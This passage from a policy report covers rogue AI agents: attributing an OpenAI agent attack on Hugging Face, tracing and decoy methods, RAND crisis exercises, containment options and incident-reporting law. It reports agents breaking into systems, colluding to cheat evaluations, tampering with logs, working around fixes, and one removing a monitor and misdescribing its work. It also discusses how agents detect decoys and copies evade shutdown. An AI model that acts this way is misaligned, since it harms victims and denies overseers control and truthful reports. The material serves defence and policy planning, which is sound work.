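| Logs and files on computers used along the way | Hosting and storage companies | Where the attack came from and where the data went |
| Account and payment details | The cloud provider or the model's supplier | Who rented the computers or the model |
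| Instructions, the model's reasoning, messages between agents | The operator, and partly the model's supplier | Whether anyone told the agent to attack |

The victim of an attack sees the harm but not the account behind it, while the supplier of a hosted model sees the account and the text going in and out, but not what the agent does elsewhere. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this division the "observability gap". In the paper's example, nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

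The two companies linked their investigations on 20 July by comparing findings. Both had found the same stolen credentials and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI reports a third match, an account at another company where the agents kept files. Each match alone could have had another explanation, but together they were convincing.

Hugging Face also needed outside records to reconstruct the attack. The company says in its fuller timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that it recovered the agents' actions from logs on a code sandbox they had used, then matched them with its own logs. It sorted the actions into about 6,280 clusters. If someone had deleted the sandbox's logs, Hugging Face would have known much less about the break-in.

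Only OpenAI had the records that could show whether a person was involved. The outside investigators read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, as well as the agents' messages, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026). Redwood Research (2026) explains that its agreement with OpenAI limited the inquiry to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from exceptions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Even so, the evidence that nobody ordered the attack comes largely from the company under investigation. In a crisis, neither the US nor the Chinese government would be likely to accept such an assurance from a developer in the other's country.

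A victim should therefore ask early for the evidence to be kept. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) adds messages between agents to the records that SC Media lists for investigators. A victim can request all of these records in its first message to a suspected operator, before it knows whether its suspicion is correct.

### Methods for tracing an agent

Researchers have begun to develop ways for victims to identify an attacking agent. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) use decoy services that appear to offer something an intruder wants, such as passwords for installing software. To get it, the agent has to fill in a form or write a short report. A program then compares this text with samples from known models, which differ in their wording, organisation and choice of details. The decoys also reveal the agent's harness, for instance by delaying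 a reply and measuring how long the agent waits.

The method picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time and the right harness out of four 92% of the time. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the names were useless, but the agents' writing still helped to identify the model. However, the method works only if the agent falls for the decoy. In an earlier experiment that Pasquini and colleagues cite, an attack agent recognised decoys in 97% of cases when its instructions described the typical clues, and in 19% when they didn't.

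The test also covered only models that the researchers had samples of. The program that analyses the writing picks the closest known model, so it would misidentify any model missing from its samples. An unreleased OpenAI research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. At best, the program might have named another OpenAI model, so the victim would have known which company to contact.

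Identifying the model does not identify the operator, since millions of people may use it. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent to the account running it. An authorised body, such as the police, places a distinctive marker in something the agent is about to read, for example an unusual reference number in a support message. It then asks the model's supplier to search its logs for that marker within a narrow period. A match identifies the session and the account. If the operator rewrites incoming text to remove such markers, the researchers hide the signal in the content itself, for example in a particular combination of subject and style that the agent needs for its task.

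In tests, simple markers worked almost perfectly when the operator was not trying to avoid detection, as is usual in a rogue AI attack. Once a marker identified the session, the supplier could read its instructions, which would often show whether the user had asked for the attack. The two methods could also work together, with the writing sample pointing to the supplier and the marker to the account.

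Both have the same large gap, which is that no supplier can search the logs when somebody runs an open-weight model on their own computers. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case. A developer would also have to search its internal systems as well as customers' accounts, because a search limited to those accounts would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that investigators can already trace individual attacks by using legal powers to combine records from several companies, and that human attackers are just as hard to trace. They are concerned that weeks-long investigations, though tolerable for a single attack, would be intolerable if there were thousands, and that even one may take too long during a national emergency.

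### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The research organisation RAND has explored what a government would do while it waited for an answer. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

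In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts services across the United States, and similar attacks occur worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading through computer systems worldwide. The agents have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate and have no known motive.

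The players' choice of response depended above all on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war that called for a forceful response, including moves to prevent Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. They considered these responses mutually exclusive because the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close cooperation.

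That conclusion is convincing for large military moves but less so for the first few hours. A government can raise the alert level of its forces while also asking another government what it sees on its networks. The conflict arises when a government takes a step it cannot easily reverse.

The players also named some no-regret measures: strengthening defences for essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Planning is the safest of these because it harms nobody. Isolating a data centre on a mistaken suspicion could cut off hospitals that rely on it, so isolation is a no-regret measure only if it is brief or the suspicion is strong.

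Many players thought that existing capabilities would not be enough for such an attack, and that once the agents had spread as far as in the second turn, an effective response might be almost impossible. They wanted the following:

- a way to shut down particular connected machines without shutting down all of them, together with the companies that make and run them
- rapid analysis of AI models and attacks, including whose agent is responsible and whether the attack was an accident
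- options for deterring other states from exploiting the crisis
- means of counterattacking the agents, with ideas ranging from cutting off one data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons
- communications that the agents could not have compromised
- backup systems for finance, food and health care
- a private channel to China about rogue AI

None of the participants was sure who would do the rapid analysis. Many pointed out that most people with the necessary knowledge work for AI companies, so the government might need partnerships with them. The government would also depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about the agents' behaviour. The evidence would therefore be divided, as it was between Hugging Face and OpenAI a year after the exercise.

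The report lists five plans that the players found missing. One covers contact with other countries, and another covers the controlled shutdown of vulnerable infrastructure. A third would keep AI research going during an attack, because some players expected that only AI-based defences could cope with AI-based attacks. The players also wanted rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks.

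The remaining playbook is for messages to the public. Two of the four groups discussed these, and they could not agree on what citizens should do. Some players favoured a kind of civil defence in which people might destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. A government would have to settle this before a crisis, because frightened people will start destroying delivery robots without waiting for advice.

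### How much the exercise proves

Smith and colleagues present their results as an initial view, and the results should carry no more weight than that. The exercise recorded what informed people said they wanted, without making them rank those wishes or pay for them. It did not measure how quickly an agency can trace an attack or shut anything down.

Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and 17 were current or former US officials. Eleven of the officials played in the fourth run, which had no analysts. The third run had one official among its 12 players. The organisers also chose many participants for their interest in AI or their work on it. The groups' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four separate cabinets would be.

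RAND's scenario settled some of the most important questions in advance. RAND deliberately concentrated on loss of control, and the agents had already spread by the second turn, so the results don't show how likely that is. The players were also told as fact, after one week, who was responsible, so they never had to act on a disputed finding or correct a mistaken one. In real cases, it has taken from days to months to establish who was responsible.

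RAND's donors for this work include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both long-standing funders of work on AI risk. RAND says its donors have no influence on its findings. A more useful check would be to repeat the exercise with players who can attribute the attack quickly and see whether they do better, as Smith and colleagues propose. RAND has continued the series with a biological scenario, which Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential*.

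### Putting numbers on the uncertainty

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much an official in the position of RAND's players can learn from outward signs. Suppose she initially thinks a state is 60% likely to be responsible, criminals 30% and a rogue AI 10%. A week then passes without any demand or apparent political aim. She judges this silence 10% likely if a state is responsible, 10% if criminals are, and 80% if a rogue AI is.

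She then uses Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising beliefs from evidence. She multiplies each starting belief by the chance of a silent week, then divides each result by the total, here 17%, so that the new beliefs add up to 100%.

| | State | Criminals | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of a silent week | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Product | 6% | 3% | 8% |
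| Belief after the silent week | 35% | 18% | 47% |

Rogue AI was the least likely explanation and is now the most likely. But a response that suits only a rogue AI would still probably be wrong, and there is a more than one-in-three chance that she would be asking the attacker for help.

The result also depends heavily on her guess about how states behave. If she thinks a state would stay silent for a week 30% of the time, which is reasonable for one that is spying or preparing for war, the state becomes the most likely culprit again at 62% and rogue AI falls to 28%. Two sensible advisers could easily disagree by that much.

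She should also allow for an accident, which would come with no demands. If she had started with a 20% chance of an ordinary failure and scaled down the other three chances, the week without demands would raise the chance of an ordinary failure to 60% and leave rogue AI at 19%. Allowing for an accident matters less after an obvious attack like RAND's, but it would have been essential during the outages of November 2026.

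To get from 47% to 90%, she needs evidence about ten times as likely under rogue AI as under the other explanations. Developers' records could provide it, but another silent week won't, because whatever kept a state quiet for the first week will probably keep it quiet for the second. Suppose every large developer searches its logs, and together the searches have a 50% chance of finding an uninstructed agent with the stolen credentials if a rogue AI is responsible, and a 1% chance of a misleading match otherwise. A match would raise her belief in rogue AI to about 98%. No match would lower it only to 31%, since the agent might be running where no developer can look.

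### What to do before the answer is known

Hugging Face did not need to know who was responsible to clean up, because removing intruders and replacing stolen credentials work equally well against a spy, a thief or a stray AI agent. Most victims can likewise finish the urgent part of their response while investigators work out who attacked them.

The calculation suggests that a victim that sees signs of an AI can also send the identifiers of the stolen credentials, the server names and the times of the attack to the main developers' security teams, and should ask them to search their internal tests as well as their customers' accounts. At worst, several companies spend a few hours on a search that finds nothing. Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. Depending on when it found the name, it might have connected the two investigations by asking early, before OpenAI's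 own alert of 19 July.

The victim also needs to be able to analyse the evidence quickly. After commercial models refused to read its attack logs, Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and check a capable model beforehand and have it ready on their own computers. This also keeps stolen passwords in the logs from reaching an outside company, which is sensible when that company might be the operator of the attacking AI.

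## Stopping an AI that has spread to other computers

At level 3, the attack continues even if the operator shuts down its own program, because copies are running on other organisations' computers. Nobody has reported such an attack, so the plans for stopping one are untested. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that even today's commercial models run across several data centres, so cutting the power at one site would not shut them down.

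Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technology. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, he warns that nobody would switch off a copy of an AI on a cloud provider's computers if it paid its own bills or ran unnoticed on a customer's account.

### Help from hosting companies

Responders first have to find the copies. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest tracing the copies' internet addresses and using tools that recognise AI-written text. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. They think shutting down copies confined to data centres would be fairly simple technically, but doubt that anyone could shut down an AI that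 had spread widely across personal computers.

Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres whose owners are easy to identify, but a copy of an AI needs very little of that power. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a model that took 10,000 or more processors to train may run on just a few.

A hosting company can suspend an account, disconnect a machine and save its contents for investigators. But a rogue copy may look much like any other customer's AI model, so the developer has to tell the company what to search for. The developer can supply the addresses the copies contact, the credentials they have stolen and a digital fingerprint of the weights file. The fingerprint would match only exact copies, since any change to the file changes the fingerprint.

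Nearly every hosting company has to delete its copies of the AI. Suppose 1,000 copies are spread evenly over ten companies, and their number doubles every two days. If nine companies delete theirs on the same day, 100 copies survive, and within a week there are 1,000 again. Contacting only the largest providers would gain very little time, so a contact list should also include small and foreign firms.

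Responders also have to cancel stolen access quickly, because an AI can use it to run another copy at the victim's expense. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes a criminal campaign in which an agent looked for leaked keys and unprotected AI servers, and the victims paid for the computing power it used. People had built and instructed the agent, so this was misuse. The security firm Symantec, which studied the campaign, concluded that each break-in could fund another.

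Barnett and colleagues also want stronger identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and freelance work websites, so that an AI can't easily earn money or rent computers. These checks might achieve less than Barnett and colleagues hope, because models did best at getting money and computing power in AISI's RepliBench tests. The checks also wouldn't stop a copy from using a stolen account whose owner has already passed them.

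If a company can't tell which of its machines hold copies of the AI, it may have to isolate a whole data centre. Disconnecting the building from outside networks stops the copies inside from reaching anyone else and keeps the machines running for investigators. Cutting the power also stops the copies from running, but erases anything held only in temporary memory. Either way, all other customers in the building lose service.

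According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), AI companies are experimenting with layered defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they depend on. A developer can build these defences for its own systems, but to shut down anyone else's it needs the owner's agreement or an order from an authority with the legal power to give one.

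### Matching the response to the incident

Gruetzemacher divides the incidents that people could still bring under control, though at great sacrifice, into two kinds. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI deliberately works against human control. In an accidental loss of control, no person or AI intends the result. For example, many AI systems may react to one another so fast that people can't intervene, or a country may depend on AI so heavily that it can no longer choose to switch the AI off.

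He recommends circuit-breakers for accidents. These are automatic cut-offs that people install beforehand and can quickly reset, like the rule that halts trading on American stock exchanges when prices plunge. Against an adversary he recommends escalation, in which officials authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Circuit-breakers are politically easy to introduce because stock markets, power grids and nuclear plants already have them, but preparing for escalation requires national-security decisions.

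Both kinds of response target the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity that an AI needs to operate. His three classes depend on how much of this a government has to restrict.

| Class | Against an adversary | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: little or no restriction of infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using AI against the rogue AI | Automatic off switches, sealed environments, steps that need a person's approval |
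| 1: serious restrictions | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying computing power, joint action with other countries | Emergency shutdown orders, dividing national networks, controls on computing power |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting links between countries |

Class 0 disrupts at most one data centre. Gruetzemacher expects a sharp jump after that, because an AI that has spread beyond one site has probably spread beyond two or three. He warns that circuit-breakers generally don't suit Class 2, since a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe, although his own table includes some for that class.

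As a rough rule, he would use a class of measures only when the incident's damage is about as large as the damage the measures would do. This keeps officials from shutting down a country's networks over a nuisance, but it doesn't account for the chance that the measure fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that disconnecting a region's data centres costs £2 billion and has a 40% chance of stopping the attack. It is then worthwhile only if the attack would otherwise do at least another £5 billion of damage. Damage already done shouldn't count, because a shutdown can't undo it.

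The agents that attacked Hugging Face are hard to classify as either an accident or an adversary. No published evidence shows that they set out to escape human control as an end in itself, so judged by intention they are closer to an accident. But they worked around OpenAI's fixes in early July, so a cut-off that resets quickly would have failed. Responders can see whether a system works around a block long before they can establish its aims. If it does, they should keep every restriction in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone.

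Gruetzemacher calls this last stage threat neutralisation. A contained AI may have left dormant copies on other devices, and lifting the restrictions too early could force responders to start again. He recommends restarting computers in a limited "safe mode" to check them. He thinks only leaving at least some of the restrictions in place indefinitely is certain to work, though he says replacing the affected equipment would come close. Barnett's work supports his caution, because a developer makes many copies of a model during ordinary training and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone.

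The framework is a useful checklist, but it isn't yet a plan. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his classes have vague borders and that he doesn't explain how responders would tell an accident from an adversary. He also leaves out cooperation between countries, which would be necessary if copies of the AI were on foreign computers.

### Vermeer's three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three extreme measures. Vermeer told Vox that people propose "wild options" without considering whether they would work or cause as many problems as they solve. His paper covers only measures that might reach the whole world and that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. He assumes that the AI has spread across the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. Most level 3 attacks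 would not meet these conditions.

### A nuclear explosion at high altitude

A nuclear warhead that explodes in space produces an electromagnetic pulse. The pulse creates high voltages in wires and other conductors on the ground, which can destroy connected electronics. At its peak strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long.

One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area would receive a weak pulse. Vermeer estimates that only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, would receive more than three-quarters of the pulse's peak strength. Covering the contiguous United States at that level would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover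 after each one.

Even then, the pulse might fail to disable its main target. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centres may have similar protection. Electricity networks are more exposed, so the pulse could cut the AI's power, but it would also cut power to hospitals, water companies and the people trying to fight the AI. If the AI could restore itself from backups, they would be worse off than before.

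The explosions would look to other nuclear powers exactly like the start of a nuclear attack, and those countries might strike back. Only communicating with them and credibly signaling what the explosions were for could reduce that risk. Vermeer concludes that the measure may not be viable, because it depends on several assumptions that are extremely unlikely to all be true. If officials know where the AI is running, they can cut the power to those buildings instead.

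### Shutting down the internet

A shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself further and its copies from coordinating. It would not delete any of the copies. Vermeer considers three methods, which a government could combine.

| Method | Who would have to act | What the AI could still use |
|---|---|---|
| The largest network companies stop telling other networks how to reach them | Nearly all of these companies, most of them probably outside the United States | Smaller and private networks |
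| The central servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numeric addresses, go offline | The 12 organisations that run them, nine of them American | Numeric addresses, and for about a day stored copies of the directory |
| Workers disconnect undersea cables and the exchange points where networks meet | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world | Satellites, private cables and connections within countries |

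He considers the domain name system perhaps the most practical target for the United States, because the three other organisations are in allied countries (Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan). But shutting it down would be a poor way to stop an AI, because a capable AI could manage without website names. The shutdown could hurt people more than the AI, since people can't remember the long numbers that the names replace.

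Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet in time, which has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 existing and planned undersea cables. But he thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Gruetzemacher gives more weight to a partial shutdown, arguing that it would still disrupt the AI, although copies would probably keep spreading.

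The harm to people would depend on how long the shutdown lasted. Banking, public safety, traffic control, military communications and the control of industrial equipment rely on the internet. People would also have to find and delete the copies without using the internet. Vermeer concludes that attacks on routing or domain names might work for a time, but only if the AI couldn't find another way to communicate.

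He discusses retaliation only for the nuclear option, but a shutdown could also start a conflict. A government whose banks and military networks suddenly lost their connections might reasonably suspect a cyberattack, especially if the United States had forced foreign companies to take part. Warning other governments would reduce that danger, but it would take time and might alert the AI.

### Sending AI against AI

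Vermeer considers two kinds of specialised AI. "Digital vermin", an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for the rogue AI's copies and delete them.

Both could reach only the machines they could break into, so they might miss copies on disconnected computers or on machines the rogue AI had secured against them. They would probably do less damage than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown. But vermin would slow down computers that people need, and any of these programs might itself get out of control. A built-in off switch would help stop them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

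A more basic problem is that an AI built to hunt the rogue AI may need as much independence as its opponent to win, while its makers need to keep it under control. Vermeer isn't sure they can have both. The hunter would have one important advantage, because its makers could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to gather small amounts of stolen computing power.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, asks whether defeating a rogue AI would mean racing to hand power to other AI systems. It discusses the researcher Paul Christiano's view that AI systems on the human side could fight as hard as rogue ones, so the outcome would depend mainly on numbers. That would reassure people only if they could trust the systems on their side.

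Vermeer judges these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. He doesn't discuss how other countries would react. A program that breaks into computers in China to delete a rogue AI would be hard to distinguish from an American cyberattack, so it too could lead to conflict.

In his example of a combined strategy, officials send in the specialised AI first, then restrict the internet, and use the nuclear pulse only if everything else fails. Gruetzemacher would contain the rogue AI before hunting for it, because hunting doesn't immediately cut off what the rogue AI needs to survive. Gruetzemacher's order seems better while the copies are multiplying quickly. But the specialised AI also needs a network to travel through, so responders would probably have to divide the internet into sections and search each one before reconnecting it.

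Vermeer calls his analysis preliminary, and it contains no experiments. Gruetzemacher was one of the paper's two peer reviewers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. The paper concludes that planning with other countries and companies in advance would allow local responses that do much less damage. A government that waits until the crisis will have mainly the extreme options left.

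### The case for prevention instead

Many people who fear a rogue AI see little point in any of these plans. They think an AI that could survive on thousands of computers while people tried to remove it could also foresee and defeat the response. Gruetzemacher attributes the assumption that such incidents are unmanageable to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.

Their colleague Barnett makes the case in more detail. He says the release of AI models that can survive without human help would be "almost impossible" to reverse, and doubts that even Vermeer's extreme measures would be enough. He would rather prevent dangerous models from being trained, because training still takes huge numbers of AI chips, which inspectors could monitor. He therefore wants governments to track the chips now, keep their production concentrated in a few places and talk to rival powers. He advises acting early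 because nobody can say in advance when it will be too late.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants AI development to slow down. In September 2026 he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. If he is right about the timing, governments also need a response plan, because they could hardly negotiate and enforce a slowdown in so few months.

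Others doubt the danger itself. Like critics of the word "rogue", Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who works at the security firm SentinelOne and advises OpenAI on risk, blame careless testing, according to Gulf News. Their criticism is a reason to fund better test environments before plans to hunt runaway copies.

### The case for preparing anyway

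An AI can spread without outmatching its opponents. Ordinary computer worms spread without any intelligence because many computers are poorly protected. The first AI to spread might be a mediocre open-weight model that found enough neglected servers. Barnett accepts that some AI systems might spread widely while being far from able to cause large-scale harm.

Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an escape when even a very capable AI would still depend on a few identifiable computers. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum essay, gives a speculative reason why an AI might escape before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. If it couldn't be sure that a stronger successor would share its goals, it might flee instead of building one.

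Partial containment can also gain time. In the earlier example, 100 copies survived and their number doubled every two days, so there would be about 100,000 after 20 days. If hosting companies kept deleting enough copies to slow the doubling to every four days, the number would take 40 days to reach 100,000. If they deleted more than half of the copies every two days, the number would fall. Companies could use the extra time to repair weaknesses, and hospitals could prepare to work offline. The AI could also use that time, so delay is much less valuable against a system that learns quickly.

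Another argument for preparing is that governments may not agree to strong prevention until something has gone badly wrong. Barnett and colleagues make this point themselves. In their "Last-minute Wake-up" plan, governments first deal with an acute emergency and then introduce worldwide monitoring of computing power. The plan works only if someone can stop the emergency. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, based on an early 2025 survey of 24 American experts, likewise found comprehensive federal action unlikely in the near term. The survey predates the incidents of 2026.

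*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, another forum essay, criticizes officials for putting far more effort into preventing incidents than into responding to them. It says that the EU's AI Act and NIST's framework for managing AI risk, among others, don't explain how countries should respond together. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) recommends that the United States make itself more resilient whatever course AI development takes, but doesn't propose restricting its pace.

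The case against preparing is strong for a level 4 attack by an AI far more capable than its opponents, but much weaker for level 3, because agreements with hosting companies cost little and could defeat an early, clumsy attempt. People on both sides of this debate also want some of the same measures. Barnett and colleagues point out that tracking where AI chips are would help in an emergency shutdown too, because responders need to know which buildings to disconnect. A government could start with chip tracking and a tested contact list, and limit its spending on hunter AI to research until somebody shows that people can control it.

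### What evidence could settle the argument

Hosting companies could safely test part of the disagreement by hiding harmless programs that use computing power as a rogue copy would, without telling the staff who have to find them. If staff at several companies regularly found such programs within hours, and removed them faster than a real AI could copy itself, Barnett would have less reason to think containment hopeless. A reliable way to prove that every copy of a model is gone would answer his objection more directly.

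If the programs stayed hidden for weeks, Gruetzemacher would have to rely less on containment and more on hardening infrastructure beforehand. Misra and Guerrero-Saade should also accept that the danger goes beyond careless testing if, in a test on a sealed network, an AI maintained its number of copies while an experienced team tried to remove it. If the United States and China agreed to inspect each other's large training runs before any level 3 attack, that would show that governments can act without a disaster first.

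## Who must be told, and who can order an AI switched off

Victims and hosting companies can't respond to an attack until they know about it, and in 2026 some victims found out only when an AI developer told them. The laws that might require developers to disclose attacks are mostly new and vary widely in what they cover.

The table applies the wording of each legal text to a hypothetical case close to the Medicare breach. While testing an unreleased model, a large American developer asks an agent to research public spending. The agent gets past the access controls of a government website and opens private files. Nobody is physically harmed, and the agent hides nothing from the developer. A court or regulator might read the texts differently.

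| Regime | Does the case count? | Who reports, and to whom? | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, if the breach is serious and the Act covers an unreleased model | The developer, to the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities | 5 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Almost certainly not | The developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation |
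| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Almost certainly not | The developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Almost certainly not | The developer, to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
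| US rules for critical infrastructure, CIRCIA (no final rule by 4 September 2026) | Only if the rules cover the website's owner and the breach is substantial | The website's owner, to CISA | 72 hours | A subpoena that a court can enforce |
| Voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA | Yes | The developer, to both agencies | None | None |

The case clearly counts only under the voluntary scheme, where a developer that stays silent faces no penalty.

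### What the state laws leave out

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it obliges them to report any "critical safety incident". The term covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to the model weights, alters them or takes them without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
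- A catastrophic risk becomes real, for example when an unsupervised cyberattack by the model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.
- Loss of control of the model causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

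The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, uses the same definition. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. If an incident causes no death, injury or disaster, the developer has to report it only if the model deceived the developer, so opening private files isn't enough, however sensitive they are.

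Even the attack on Hugging Face may have fallen outside California's law. It injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. The best argument for including it is that the agents tried to tamper with logs, which looks like deception of the developer. OpenAI could answer that this didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe, and could say the same about the agent that removed a monitor in October and then described its work falsely. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies, and if it decides that one doesn't, the reporting rule doesn't require it to tell the state that it considered the question.

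The state might still learn of the case another way. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must send California a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A careful developer would mention the website breach there, since it shows what the agent can do when nobody is watching. But the developer writes the assessment, and the breach could be months old by the time the state receives the summary.

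Employees may also alert the authorities. The California law protects staff who manage these risks when they go to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who was only worried about the private files might not qualify. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's act has none, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

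The most serious omission in the three laws' reporting rules is that none requires a developer to tell the organisation whose website its agent broke into. Reports go to state officials instead. California's officials may pass a report on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. The list doesn't include foreign governments or private companies, so California could have received a report about the Medicare breach while Services Australia knew nothing about it. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which is broader but still leaves out a company such as Hugging Face. Only the voluntary American practices include telling the victim, and a legislature could require it by adding one sentence to the law.

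The fines are also small. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, less than OpenAI was spending every two days to review its old logs. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. New York originally planned penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but cut them to $1 million and $3 million when it amended the act. Smaller developers must report too, but both states fine only large ones for failing to do so.

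Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will check whether the developer follows its own safety framework, which includes how it identifies and responds to critical incidents. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that neither side may have a financial interest in the other and that the fee can't depend on the result. An auditor who reads the logs could find incidents that the company missed or wrongly decided not to report. But the developer chooses the auditor and can restrict note-taking and copying.

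### What the European rules cover

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. This is one of four duties in Article 55(1), according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Private files about identifiable people might fall under the last of these, but the aggregate statistics the agent saw in Australia probably wouldn't.

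The code of practice, a voluntary text that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists major cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, among the serious incidents. First reports are due within two to 15 days, depending on severity. The two-day deadline is for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and it applies even if the developer only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. The developer then has to update its report until the incident is over.

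The example is harder because the model is unreleased. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could therefore argue that its test falls outside the Act, although its agent broke into a real website. But act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the code's incident duties as covering a model's whole life, including the time before release. A developer that has signed the code would struggle to justify not reporting the incident, while one that hasn't could rely on the Act's narrower wording. The Commission should settle this question before another incident occurs, since the most serious known cases of 2026 arose in tests.

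Providers of AI systems classed as high-risk have a separate duty to report incidents. The classification depends on what a system does, such as selecting job applicants. Under draft guidance described by the law firm Freshfields, providers would have 15 days, or two in urgent cases, to report to the national authority where the incident happened. An agent that a developer is testing would rarely count as high-risk, but a hospital's or bank's agent might. The same break-in could therefore have to be reported to different offices, depending on whose agent did it.

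Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach their duties on general-purpose models. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, though the fine for a first late report would presumably be much smaller.

### What the American federal rules cover

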